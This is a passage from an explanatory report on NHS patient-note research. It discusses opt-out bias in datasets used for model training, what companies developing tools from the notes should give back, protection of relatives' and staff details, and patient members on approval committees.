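The effect of opt-outs on research data depends on who opts out. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 patients have a stigmatised illness and 5,700 patients opt out. If people with the illness opt out at the same rate as everyone else, researchers will find that 2% of the remaining patients have it. If a fifth of the people with the illness opt out, researchers will find that 1.7% have it, and a model trained on the remaining notes will have fewer examples of the illness to learn from.

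medConfidential replies that researchers keep predicting such damage and never demonstrate it. It points out that opt-out rates are similar in rich and poor areas, and that England's cancer registry survived an opt-out that its managers had said would ruin it. These are good reasons to doubt the more dramatic warnings. But researchers can't easily measure bias from records they are not allowed to see, and the public figures don't break opt-outs down by illness or ethnicity. Tazare et al. (2024) had only limited aggregated data on who opted out around the 2021 scheme, so they used hypothetical examples to discuss the consequences for research.

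An opt-in system would probably cause more bias, and the Brighton jurors gave this as a reason to prefer an opt-out. A sensible policy for notes would be to honour opt-outs even where the law doesn't require it, and to publish how many records each project lost to opt-outs and from which groups.

### What should companies give back?

If a company builds a product from notes that NHS staff wrote, the public has paid for the notes and may pay again for the product. Focus group members suggested that the NHS should get a discount on any tool developed from donated notes. A trust could also ask for a share of the revenue, or for the right to keep using the tool if the company is sold.

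Companies can argue that they take the financial risk, have skills that hospitals lack, and benefit patients by making a tool that works. These claims are often true, but they don't determine what the hospital should get in return. A discount is worth little if the tool is useless, and a large payment might tempt a trust in financial trouble to approve a project it would otherwise refuse. Patients who object to any company using their notes won't change their minds because the hospital got a good deal, so a fair return can't replace the opt-out.

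### Relatives and staff

One Brighton juror wanted more protection for text partly because it may contain sensitive information about other people, such as Mrs Ellery's son Daniel. Asking Daniel for permission to use the sentence about his treatment would be fair to him, but the hospital would have to tell him what his mother's record contained, which could breach her confidence. Removing the sentence is usually better, since a study of heart drugs doesn't need it.

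Some clinicians in Fitzpatrick's groups worried about legal consequences and wanted their own details removed. Participants also recognised that doctors might not want researchers to read their personal views of a patient, though patients might reply that they have to live with those views in their records. Most projects can remove staff names without losing anything useful. But a study of whether certain wards miss doses would need to keep some information about who did what, and its reviewers should decide whether that is justified.

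### What have patients on committees changed?

Both the jurors and the focus groups wanted patients to help decide who may use notes. Some committees already have patient members, including the one at South London and Maudsley, but there is little evidence of how they affect decisions. Neither text study compared committees with and without patient members, or counted the projects that patients had changed or stopped.

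Patient involvement doesn't guarantee that a committee will foresee public objections. A member of the public had reviewed Foresight, for example, but GPs' leaders still objected to it. Recruitment may be part of the problem, because members of Fitzpatrick's patient group said application processes often put off newcomers by stressing experience. Committees could provide better evidence by publishing what their patient members asked for and whether the project changed as a result.
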